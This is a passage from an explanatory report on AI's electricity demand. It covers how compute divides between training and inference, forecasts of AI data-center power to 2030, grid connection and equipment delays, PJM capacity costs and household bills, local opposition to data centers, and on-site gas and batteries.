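If computing per watt improved by its usual factor of 1.4, the total power draw of these chips grew by a factor of about 1.9, and the energy needed for a given amount of agentic work fell by about 60% in one year. That would be a considerably larger drop than expected from efficiency trends in FLOP per joule.

Even so, 4.6 is less than half of ten, and agents may be pushing demand up faster than the old token counts suggest. Quilici and colleagues report that long agentic jobs now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. That growth can't last, since a year of it would be a 4,000-fold increase, but it shows how much demand a single group of users can add.

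### How compute divides between training and inference

A widely used model soon needs more computing for inference than its final training run did. Training takes three times as many FLOP per token as inference, so inference matches training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 47 trillion tokens. Google processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, so it reaches that total in 11 hours, and Meta's employees used more in a month. This comparison somewhat overstates the computing used for inference, because cached tokens skip most of the arithmetic and Google spreads its traffic over several models, but the margin is large enough that correcting for these factors wouldn't change the conclusion.

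Final training runs also use a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of all AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Final runs took 10–23% of research and development compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If the same range holds for the five large developers, their final runs would take at most about 11% of the world's AI compute even if they used all their compute for research and development. They also use compute to serve users, so the real share must be well below that.

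Experiments are the main uncertainty in estimating inference's share of AI's energy use. Our World in Data concludes that inference probably dominates, partly because training Grok 4 took only about 0.2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025, but that figure leaves out the experiments behind Grok 4. The IEA also holds that the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", without giving a percentage. The state-owned company China Telecom forecasts that inference will make up 80% of China's compute market by 2029 (Stan, 2026, *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents*). Inference is probably the largest single use of AI computing today, but this evidence is consistent with a share of either 50% or 80%.

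Known requests account for only a small part of the 155 TWh. The IEA calculated that 10 billion requests a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. Ritchie points out that this is only about 2% of the 155 TWh. The token counts give a similar estimate of 3–8 TWh a year, if all the world's tokens would occupy 3–8% of the Blackwell chips.

The 155 TWh figure is unlikely to be the mistake, because the IEA calculates it from the number of servers shipped and their power draw, not from guesses about requests. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation for the gap is AI that people use without asking for it, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, content moderation and translation. Video generation may add a lot, since the IEA estimates that one video can take hundreds to thousands of times as much energy as a short text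 answer. Some of the rest must come from experiments, models larger than Kimi K2.6, and half-empty batches, which can easily multiply the energy per token several times.

### When cheaper tokens save energy

Making inference more efficient can raise the total energy it uses, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Whether it does depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose an improvement cuts both the price and the energy of a token by a factor f, and the number of tokens people use then grows by f^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Total energy changes by a factor of

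f^ε ÷ f = f^(ε − 1).

If prices fall tenfold and ε is 0.5, people use 3.2 times as many tokens and total energy falls by 68%. If ε is 1.5, they use 32 times as many and total energy more than triples. If ε is 1, total energy stays the same.

Lower prices probably won't increase use much for tasks that people already do as often as they want. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day won't ask a hundred just because each one gets cheaper, especially if the chatbot is free. Agents are different because, as the IEA notes, they can run continuously without anyone waiting for an answer, so human attention no longer limits their use. When prices fall, a company can also run more attempts at the same problem or do more checking of the results.

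The number of tokens rose about tenfold a year, and the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, so efficiency gains did not reduce total electricity use. But we can't infer the price elasticity of demand from this growth, because models also became much more capable over the same period, and many people would have started using them even at constant prices.

One part of the rebound is easier to see in prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The quality-adjusted price of inference fell by about half in a year. However, the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. Buyers got better answers instead of lower bills. If energy per token fell at the same rate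 as price per token, energy per task did not fall either.

This seems to contradict the IEA, which finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and Epoch AI, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The estimates measure different things. Tasks that 2024 models could already do have become far cheaper, but many customers have moved on to newer models and harder tasks.

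How much an efficiency improvement increases use also depends on the kind of improvement. Better batching or a smaller model saves chip time as well as electricity, and chips are the larger cost, so prices can fall a lot and use can grow. Running chips at lower voltage saves electricity but takes more chips for the same work, so the owner has no reason to lower prices and use hardly grows.

When chips are scarce, the number of chips determines total electricity use in the short run. If every rack is busy, more efficient software lets the operator serve more tokens, but the racks draw about as much power as before. Efficiency then affects electricity use mainly by changing how many racks companies buy. They have a reason to buy more if each rack brings in more revenue by serving more customers, but they can get by with fewer if demand for tokens levels off.

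## How much electricity will AI use by 2030?

AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. Converted to the same unit, the main forecasts for 2030 range from 465 TWh to about 1,700 TWh. If companies keep adding capacity at the 2026 rate, AI data centers will use roughly 490–770 TWh in 2030. For comparison, Germany generates about 485 TWh a year.

### AI's share today

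The IEA estimates that data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025. That is 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI-focused sites account for a third of the data-center total. In the United States, data centers use 5% of electricity and AI-focused ones probably about 2%, according to Our World in Data, compared with 12% for air conditioning. Data centers' share is much higher in some places, at more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

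Estimates of current use already differ. The research firm S&P Global puts data center use in 2025 at 788 TWh, over 60% more than the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data attributes 150–200 TWh of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. The rest probably comes from differences in method, since S&P starts from the capacity of buildings and assumes how much of it their owners use.

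AI's share of data center electricity is less certain than the total. EPRI cites an IEA estimate that AI took 15% in 2024, which would be 62 TWh. But the IEA now says AI-focused use grew 50% in 2025, which implies about 103 TWh in 2024. Either the IEA revised its estimate or it changed what it counts as AI.

Epoch AI estimates power capacity instead of energy use. It multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the site's power needs, and got about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. This is what the sites would draw if all the chips ran at full power at once, and it includes chips that buyers had not yet installed.

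These two estimates are fairly consistent. Using 155 TWh in a year means drawing 17.7 GW on average. If AI capacity grew from about 17 GW to 30 GW during 2025, it averaged 23–24 GW, so the chips drew about 75% of their maximum. That is close to the 70% that EPRI assumes when it converts AI's energy use into capacity.

### The main forecasts

In its central forecast, the Base Case, the IEA expects data center electricity use to almost double to 945 TWh in 2030. It expects use at AI-focused sites to triple to 465 TWh.

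EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in their August 2025 white paper that AI capacity would pass 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with half of it in the United States. A year later, Ostrovsky wrote that the United States alone could reach 100 GW if the trend continues. The think tank RAND gave the highest forecast in *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), estimating that AI would need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and as much as 327 GW by 2030.

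The most detailed forecast of electricity use by all US data centers is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Its estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521–843 TWh.

The table converts these forecasts to the same units, assuming that AI sites draw 60% of their capacity on average.

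| Forecast for 2030 | Covers | As published | Average power | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | AI, world | 465 TWh | 53 GW | 465 TWh |
| EPRI | AI, world | over 100 GW | 60 GW | 526 TWh |
| RAND | AI, world | 327 GW | 196 GW | 1,720 TWh |
| EPRI | AI, US | over 50 GW | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Ostrovsky | AI, US | 100 GW | 60 GW | 526 TWh |
| IEA | All data centers, US | 426 TWh | 49 GW | 426 TWh |
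| Smith and colleagues | All data centers, US | 649 TWh | 74 GW | 649 TWh |

### Capacity and energy

Forecasts in gigawatts usually mean capacity, while forecasts in terawatt-hours mean energy used. The conversion takes one line in each direction:

465 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 53 GW on average
100 GW × 60% × 8,760 hours ≈ 526 TWh.

EPRI's worldwide forecast for AI's energy use is only 13% higher than the IEA's, although its power figure is 100 GW and the IEA's is 53 GW. The 13% gap depends on the share of capacity that data centers are assumed to use. The IEA calculates that they draw 48% of their installed capacity on average. At that rate, 100 GW would use 420 TWh a year, less than the IEA's forecast for AI.

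The assumed load can change a published forecast substantially. EPRI converts Berkeley Lab's previous forecast (2024) into 45–90 GW in one place and 74–132 GW in another, probably because the two conversions assume different loads.

Ostrovsky compares the 100 GW of capacity forecast for US AI with the 120 GW that US industry used on average in 2025. At 60% load, those data centers would average 60 GW, half as much as industry. That is still more than the IEA forecasts for all US data centers in 2030.

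### Counting chips, money or applications

Forecasters can start from expected chip shipments, companies' spending plans, or the power that data centers have requested from utilities.

The IEA and Berkeley Lab both start with shipments of servers. They add up the machines in use each year, subtract the old ones and estimate how much power each draws:

average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power).

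For example, a server that draws 3 kW when idle and 10 kW at full load averages 6.5 kW if it is busy half the time. Multiplying that average by the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

Forecasts for the United States differ widely even when they use the same method. Berkeley Lab's central figure is 52% above the IEA's, and its lowest is 22% above. Much of that gap probably comes from different estimates of current use. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) describes the Berkeley forecast as a doubling, which implies that US data centers use around 325 TWh a year now. The IEA estimates 224 TWh for 2025 and expects nearly the same growth, 1.9 times.

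How heavily AI servers are used may explain part of the difference. When Smith and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, higher idle power and utilization had the largest effect, raising the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh. More shipments of specialized graphics chips raised it only to 664 TWh, while a shorter working life for AI chips lowered it to 590 TWh. Few operators publish utilization, so assumptions about it are among the hardest to check.

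Forecasts for China differ even more. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports an industry forecast of 774 TWh for the country's data centers, compared with the IEA's 277 TWh. The forecasts again start from different baseline consumption figures, roughly 200 TWh and 117 TWh. Replacing the IEA's figures for both countries with the national forecasts would raise its world total for 2030 from 945 to 1,665 TWh.

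EPRI and Epoch AI compared several ways to project AI capacity from a base of 10 GW in 2025:

| Basis | Growth per year | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed computing, less efficiency gains | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Capital spending grows as in 2025 | 40% (spending) | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Capital spending slows, as Bloomberg forecasts | 5% (spending) | 60 GW | 30 GW |

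Capacity can grow fast even when spending grows slowly, because each year's chips add to those already running. Even in the slowest-growth row, capacity rises sixfold. The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected worldwide growth of more than 130 GW by 2030, in line with the second row. EPRI warns that none of these projections is robust evidence, especially for the end of the decade, because they all depend on AI investment staying very high.

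The US figures also rest on the assumption that half of AI capacity is in the United States. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in their list of AI supercomputers. At that share, 100 GW worldwide would mean 75 GW in the United States instead of 50 GW.

RAND's forecast is much higher than EPRI's mainly because it starts from a larger base. According to EPRI, RAND used the 70% growth rate of the table's second row. But RAND estimated that AI had 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025 and expected another 10 GW that year. Five years of 70% growth from there gives

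20.7 GW × 1.7^5 ≈ 294 GW,

close to the published 327 GW. The same growth from 10 GW gives 142 GW.

A newer base also seems to explain why Epoch AI's forecast for the United States doubled within a year. Ostrovsky gives no derivation for the 100 GW, but applying EPRI's 64% growth to the 30 GW of late 2025 and giving the United States half leads to almost the same number by the end of 2029:

30 GW × 1.64^4 × 50% ≈ 108 GW.

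Power companies and grid operators base their forecasts on applications for grid connections, which can easily overstate demand because developers often apply to several utilities for one project and keep whichever site gets power first. When the utility AEP Ohio tightened its requirements in 2025, its queue of data centers fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). In Texas, applications from large users, mostly data centers, grew from 63 GW to over 230 GW in 13 months, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85 GW. Adding up such queues would give a forecast far above RAND's.

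### Steady or compounding growth

The IEA forecasts nearly linear growth in AI's electricity use. AI-focused data centers added about 52 TWh in 2025 and would need to add 62 TWh a year to reach 465 TWh in 2030. Their growth rate would fall from 50% in 2025 to an average of 25% a year. RAND and EPRI, in their chip-based projections, assume growth of at least 64% every year.

The IEA expects slower growth because of memory chip shortages, long waits for grid connections and investor doubts. Those limits have already changed its forecasts. In 2025, its most optimistic case, Lift-Off, had data center electricity use tripling between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. In 2026, it cut that case to 1,008 TWh, only 7% above the central forecast. Its lowest case is 833 TWh, so its range for 2030 is narrower than Berkeley Lab's range for the United States alone.

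The IEA expects some limits to ease after 2030, and its cases for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 TWh. Chip-based projections account for limits on chip factory capacity but generally assume that buyers will have enough power and money to run every chip produced.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent data fit the higher forecasts for AI and the IEA's forecast for data centers as a whole. EPRI's trend implied about 16 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, and RAND expected about 21 GW, but Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW. Only a small part of the gap between EPRI's figure and Epoch AI's comes from method, since EPRI allowed 1.5 kW for each H100 and Epoch AI now allows 1.75 kW.

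Forecasts of electricity use by all US data centers have also risen. In May 2024, EPRI's highest scenario put their share of US electricity in 2030 at 9.1%. The lowest estimate in Berkeley Lab's 2026 report is 9.5%.

The IEA did better on total data center electricity use, which grew 17% in 2025, as it had projected. Its central forecast for 2030 has hardly changed, but AI's share of that forecast may have risen. According to EPRI's summary, the 2025 forecast had AI's electricity use quadrupling by 2030, which would take it from 62 TWh to about 250 TWh. The IEA now forecasts 465 TWh. If both figures count the same things, faster projected growth in AI has offset slower projected growth elsewhere.

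Forecasts of electricity demand can also be far too high. In the Pacific Northwest, demand grew 7% a year for two decades, and planners around 1970 assumed that this growth would continue. A group of public utilities began building five nuclear plants to meet the expected demand. The energy crises of the 1970s ended the trend, and in 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. It completed only one plant, and some customers are still paying for the others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that utilities should plan for a wide range of outcomes. In EPRI's current scenarios for US data centers, the highest growth is more than twice the lowest.

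### What the data to late 2026 favor

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year. If efficiency improved at its usual rate, AI power capacity would grow about 1.9-fold, from 30 GW in late 2025 to about 56 GW by the end of 2026. That is above RAND's projected path to 68 GW in 2027.

An estimate based on spending gives a smaller increase. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals planned $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, so the money would buy 14–18 GW, compared with 26 GW in the chip estimate. Some of the spending goes to other things, but the total also leaves out many buyers of AI chips, including most Chinese companies.

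Suppose that companies keep adding 14–26 GW a year without any further growth. Capacity in mid-2030 would then be

low: 30 GW + 4.5 × 14 GW = 93 GW, or 490 TWh a year at 60% load
high: 30 GW + 4.5 × 26 GW = 147 GW, or 770 TWh a year.

Old chips will be retired in the meantime, which would lower both figures somewhat. Even so, the IEA's 465 TWh looks more like what would happen if spending stopped growing than like a middle estimate. That is consistent with the IEA's forecast of $3.9 trillion in data center spending from 2026 to 2030, which averages $780 billion a year, barely more than this one group of companies planned for 2026.

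AI would reach RAND's figure of 327 GW in 2030 only if growth continued at nearly its present pace. After reaching 68 GW in 2027, AI companies would have to add an average of 86 GW a year for three years, at a cost of $3.4–4.3 trillion a year. Spending would reach that level by about 2029 if it kept rising 75% a year. But the spending planned for 2026 already uses almost all the cash the largest companies generate, so lenders and shareholders would have to supply most of the increase.

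The most likely outcome is therefore above the IEA's forecast for AI and well below RAND's. At 770 TWh, AI's electricity use would be equal to 2.4% of what the world generated in 2025. RAND's forecast is equal to 5.4%, which is more than a third of what the United States uses today.

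## What delays electricity for data centers, and how do developers get it sooner?

A developer can build a gigawatt data center in the United States in about two years, but the electricity often takes longer. A new power plant takes almost five years from its grid application to operation, and one large utility has quoted waits of up to seven years for a big connection. The country has spare electricity in most hours of the year, but the grid can't always deliver enough to a particular place when demand peaks. Developers get around the delay mainly by burning gas on site or by accepting a grid connection that the operator can interrupt.

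### How long each step takes

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, which roughly matches the construction schedule. Epoch AI times projects from the first land clearing until facility power passes 1 GW. It allows only 150 days between a finished roof and the first working servers. Most steps outside the site take longer.

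| Step | Wait | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt data center | about 2 years | US |
| New power plant, from grid application to operation | 4.8 years (median) | US, first half of 2026 |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | advanced economies, 2025 |
| Grid connection for a data center above 100 MW | up to 7 years | northern Virginia, 2024 |
| Large power transformer | 2.5 years on average, 3–5 for the biggest | US, 2025–26 |
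| Switchgear | 10 months on average, 2–3 years for some types | US, early 2026 |
| Local permits and consent | no fixed time | – |

Some of these waits overlap, so the slowest step matters more than the total.

The developer of a new power plant has to apply to the grid operator, which studies how the plant would change the flow of power and what lines or substations would need upgrading. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the typical plant completed in 2008 had taken 22 months from application to operation, rising to 36 months for plants completed in 2015 and 55 months for those completed in 2024. The wait may now be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

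Those medians count only the plants that developers finished. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of newer Berkeley Lab data. Developers withdraw more than 40% of projects even after signing a connection agreement. Projects that are later withdrawn take up the operator's time and make it hard to plan upgrades for the rest. At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of plants and storage were waiting to connect, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier.

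Transmission lines take even longer. The four to eight years in the table come from the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that American utilities "got out of practice" during 25 years in which demand hardly grew. They had spare capacity from the expansions of the 1980s and 1990s.

Utilities also study large customers before connecting them. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the Virginia utility Dominion Energy told customers in August 2024 that sites above 100 MW could wait up to seven years. Dominion has since proposed studying applications in batches and limiting the power in each batch. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that the resulting queue could take 15 years to clear, according to News From The States. The group opposes the proposal, so 15 years is probably a worst case.

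Speculative and duplicate applications also lengthen the queues. The Texas queue for large loads reached about 410 GW in April 2026, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Utilities now ask developers for more money up front, so that other customers aren't left paying for equipment built for a data center that never opens. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for.

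Even after a connection is approved, developers can wait years for transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output for long-distance transmission and lower it again near the customer. A Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that power plants use. Demand for the power plant units had grown 274% since 2019. In July 2026, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reported waits of three to five years for the largest units, up from 24–30 months before the boom. It also gave an average of 128 weeks, which may come from the 2025 survey. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) put the longest waits at four years.

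Prices and waits for some transformer products may already have peaked. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* summarizes a report by the research firm Rystad Energy, which found that manufacturers are adding capacity and that buyers are turning to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

Switchgear, the equipment that routes power and isolates faults, is usually quicker to get. Giga Energy, a vendor, cites an average wait of 44 weeks but says the medium-voltage switchgear that data centers specify can take two to three years. As a vendor, it has a reason to stress shortages, and it concedes that some manufacturers disagree.

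### Enough energy, too little peak power

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the constraint in the United States is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid, not a shortage of energy. Figures from PJM Interconnection support the claim that there is no shortage. PJM runs the grid and wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. Its area includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

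PJM's load averaged about 96 GW in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures in Utility Dive (2026), while its forecast summer peak for the year was 156 GW. Average load was therefore roughly 60 GW below the peak that PJM must be ready to serve, so in an average hour many of its power plants stand idle or run below capacity. A new gigawatt data center could run on that spare capacity for most of the year.

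The grid operator PJM aims to have more capacity than its forecast peak demand so that it can cope with breakdowns. It fell about 0.2 GW short of that reserve target for the year starting in June 2026 and 6.5 GW short for the following year, Utility Dive reported. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) cites PJM's forecast that the summer peak will reach 183 GW by 2030, and concludes that constraints outside the market keep developers from building power plants fast enough. Higher prices therefore bring in little new supply in the short run.

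A spare power plant in Illinois doesn't help a data center in Virginia if the transmission lines between them are full. This shortage is unlikely to cause widespread blackouts, Gramlich says, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably. Instead, they make new customers wait or offer them a provisional connection that the utility can cut when the grid is strained.

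### New rules for large loads

US states regulate retail electricity sales, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. Data centers do not clearly fall under either. In December 2025, FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to create three services for data centers built next to power plants. One is a temporary connection that PJM can interrupt until the utility finishes its grid upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

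On June 18, 2026, FERC told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or change them within 60 days. It asked for quicker studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and clear terms for data centers with their own generation. It also wanted new services for flexible loads and a way to study power plants together with the data centers they would serve. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. The orders don't cover most of Texas, whose main grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

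PJM proposed to curtail large loads that didn't bring matching new generation, but on October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan. FERC thought it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM proposed reviewing large loads and power plants together in a single one-year study (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year study would be a large improvement for power plants, which in 2025 typically needed well over three years to get a connection agreement, but it wouldn't speed up the construction that follows.

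PJM is also trying to add supply. A fast track lets it consider up to ten large power plant requests a year (PJM, 2026). It also planned a one-time "backstop" auction to buy 6.8 GW of capacity. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). Under the revised plan, bidding opens on March 1, 2027, and PJM names the winners on May 10 (Marcellus Drilling News, *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*, 2026).

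Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could be much smaller, as little as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A cut of that size shows how uncertain the forecasts were, and PJM's customers have been paying for capacity based on such forecasts.

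### Did data centers raise electricity bills?

PJM pays power plants to be available at future peaks. It buys this capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, based on its demand forecast. Higher forecast demand raises the price for everyone, so a data center can add to household bills before anyone has built it.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of the cost data centers caused. Utility Dive reported its figures for the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive those for the auction of July 2026:

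| Auction | Total cost | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |
| Last four auctions together | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion (46%) |

Data centers that did not exist yet accounted for $6.2 billion, almost all of the December cost. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports the monitor's finding that speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%. The monitor attributed $21.3 billion of capacity costs over three years to the forecasts. In its headline, the association blames forecasts of unbuilt data centers for $47 billion, but that is the total cost of the capacity over those years.

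The effect on the whole wholesale price is smaller, because capacity is only one part of it. In the first seven months of 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market, or 9% of the wholesale price. That price had risen 46% in a year, from $79.57 to $116.53. Even if the entire $10.48 were new, it would explain only

10.48 ÷ (116.53 − 79.57) ≈ 28%

of the increase. The monitor's figure leaves out any effect of data centers on energy and transmission charges, so their full share could be higher.

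The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 10.6 megawatt-hours a year. If it paid the full $10.48 per megawatt-hour, data centers would add about $110 a year, or $9 a month, to its bill. The real amount depends on the local utility and how much electricity the household uses at peak times.

Critics of this account blame PJM's forecasts more than the data centers. Ostrovsky points out that data center demand has also surged in Texas, which relies less on forecasts to set prices, and that prices there rose only in line with the national average. An article in RTO Insider argues that data centers are so hard to forecast that PJM's customers may have paid billions of dollars unnecessarily. The dispute is largely about blame, since the monitor also thinks the forecasts drove up the cost, and customers paid it whether or not the forecasts were right.

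Retail prices provide better evidence for the other side. A 2025 Berkeley Lab study cited by Ostrovsky found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, often rose less than the national average. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new customer that runs day and night helps pay for them. The consultancy E3 (2026) argues that data centers can still ease pressure on rates this way if utilities charge them under well-designed tariffs. But this works only while the grid has spare capacity, and most of the period up to 2025 came before PJM's expensive auctions affected bills.

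Data centers' effects on electricity prices also vary within a state. A *Nature Energy* study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, described in *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026), estimated that data centers raised 2025 wholesale prices by nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth and nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. A statewide average can hide a large local increase, so the Texas comparison is weaker than it looks. The study also estimated that data centers across four grids paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth.

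In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from these costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own generation, or else to buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

### Local opposition and the November elections

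A project also needs a town that will accept it. In a survey from the summer of 2026 by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Ballotpedia News' *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) breaks down the results:

| Result | Number |
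|---|---|
| Full bans approved | 5 |
| Partial bans approved, such as bans on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums approved | 3 |
| Zoning rules, voter-approval rules and financial guarantees approved | 5 |
| Rezonings and other binding measures in favor of data centers defeated | 6 |
| Non-binding votes against data centers | 9 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments.

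More than half of the data center measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) were in Ohio. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, which rules out the kind of AI site companies now build. In a poll a month earlier, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary statewide ban on new construction.

Each local ban covers only one community, and a developer can look for land elsewhere, so the state elections could matter more. Ruddock (2026) reports in the opinion article *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns about how data centers affect utility bills. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data center construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had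 urged her opponent, the sitting governor, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

Two of the country's five largest AI sites, Stargate Abilene in Texas and Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia, are in states whose next governor has called for a pause. None of these politicians had stopped a project by early December, and a pause on construction would not shut down sites that are already running. But the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned earlier in 2026 that opposition had already caused some major projects to be canceled and could weaken the credit quality of others.

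### Gas turbines on site

A data center with its own power plant can open before its grid connection is ready. The best-known example is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Ostrovsky, xAI used gas turbines to bring 140 MW online in 122 days, while a typical power plant that connects to the grid takes almost five years.

A gigawatt is seven times as much. If xAI had kept adding 140 MW every 122 days, it would have needed

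(1,000 ÷ 140) × 122 days ≈ 870 days,

or 2.4 years, to reach 1 GW. Developers can install turbines in parallel and go faster than this, but only if they can get enough of them. Waits for heavy electrical equipment, turbines included, have grown from months to years, according to The Next Web. Ordinary power companies want the same machines. Gas plants waiting for a grid connection totaled 305 GW in mid-2026, 66% more than at the end of 2024.

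xAI's speed came at a cost to its neighbors. Its turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers who analyzed the area's air for *TIME* in 2025 found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed them. The gas can aggravate respiratory diseases. Turbines with pollution controls, or sites far from towns, would do less harm, but a developer that needs a full air permit first can't count on repeating the 122 days.

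Few other companies have built on-site plants at this speed. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that developers are planning many projects with on-site gas, mostly in the United States, but satellite tracking shows that many of them are still at an early stage, which the IEA attributes to technical and financial hurdles. An off-grid site also has to own spare turbines, because it has no other supply when one breaks down.

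The insurance broker Howden calculated that if data centers kept growing at current rates while their share of US grid capacity stayed at its 2025 level of 5%, they would have to generate up to 58% of their power on site by 2030, or roughly 110 GW. Howden considers this unlikely. On-site gas is a proven way to supply hundreds of megawatts quickly, but because of the turbine shortage, it probably can't supply most of the gigawatts that developers want this decade.

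### Power swings and batteries

AI training is a difficult load for a small power plant. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results or save a copy of the model, so the site's power demand can fall and rise again within seconds. Many other customers and generators help absorb these swings on a large grid, but the turbines at an isolated site have to follow them alone. The IEA warns that the swings can stretch the capabilities of on-site gas plants.

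Batteries respond much faster than turbines, and smoothing the swings takes little stored energy. Suppose that a gigawatt site's demand jumps by 300 MW for ten seconds. Covering the jump takes

300 MW × 10 s = 3,000 MJ ≈ 0.8 MWh.

Running the whole site for four hours would take 4,000 MWh, almost 5,000 times as much. A battery for smoothing therefore needs high power but little energy capacity.

A developer may still want the larger battery, because it could also power the site when the grid operator interrupts supply. The IEA calls on-site storage "a critical technology for the next generation of AI data centres" and thinks that, with the right incentives, it could make data centres an asset to the grid. But because a battery only stores energy, it can make a gas plant or an interruptible connection more useful without replacing either.

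### Solar with storage

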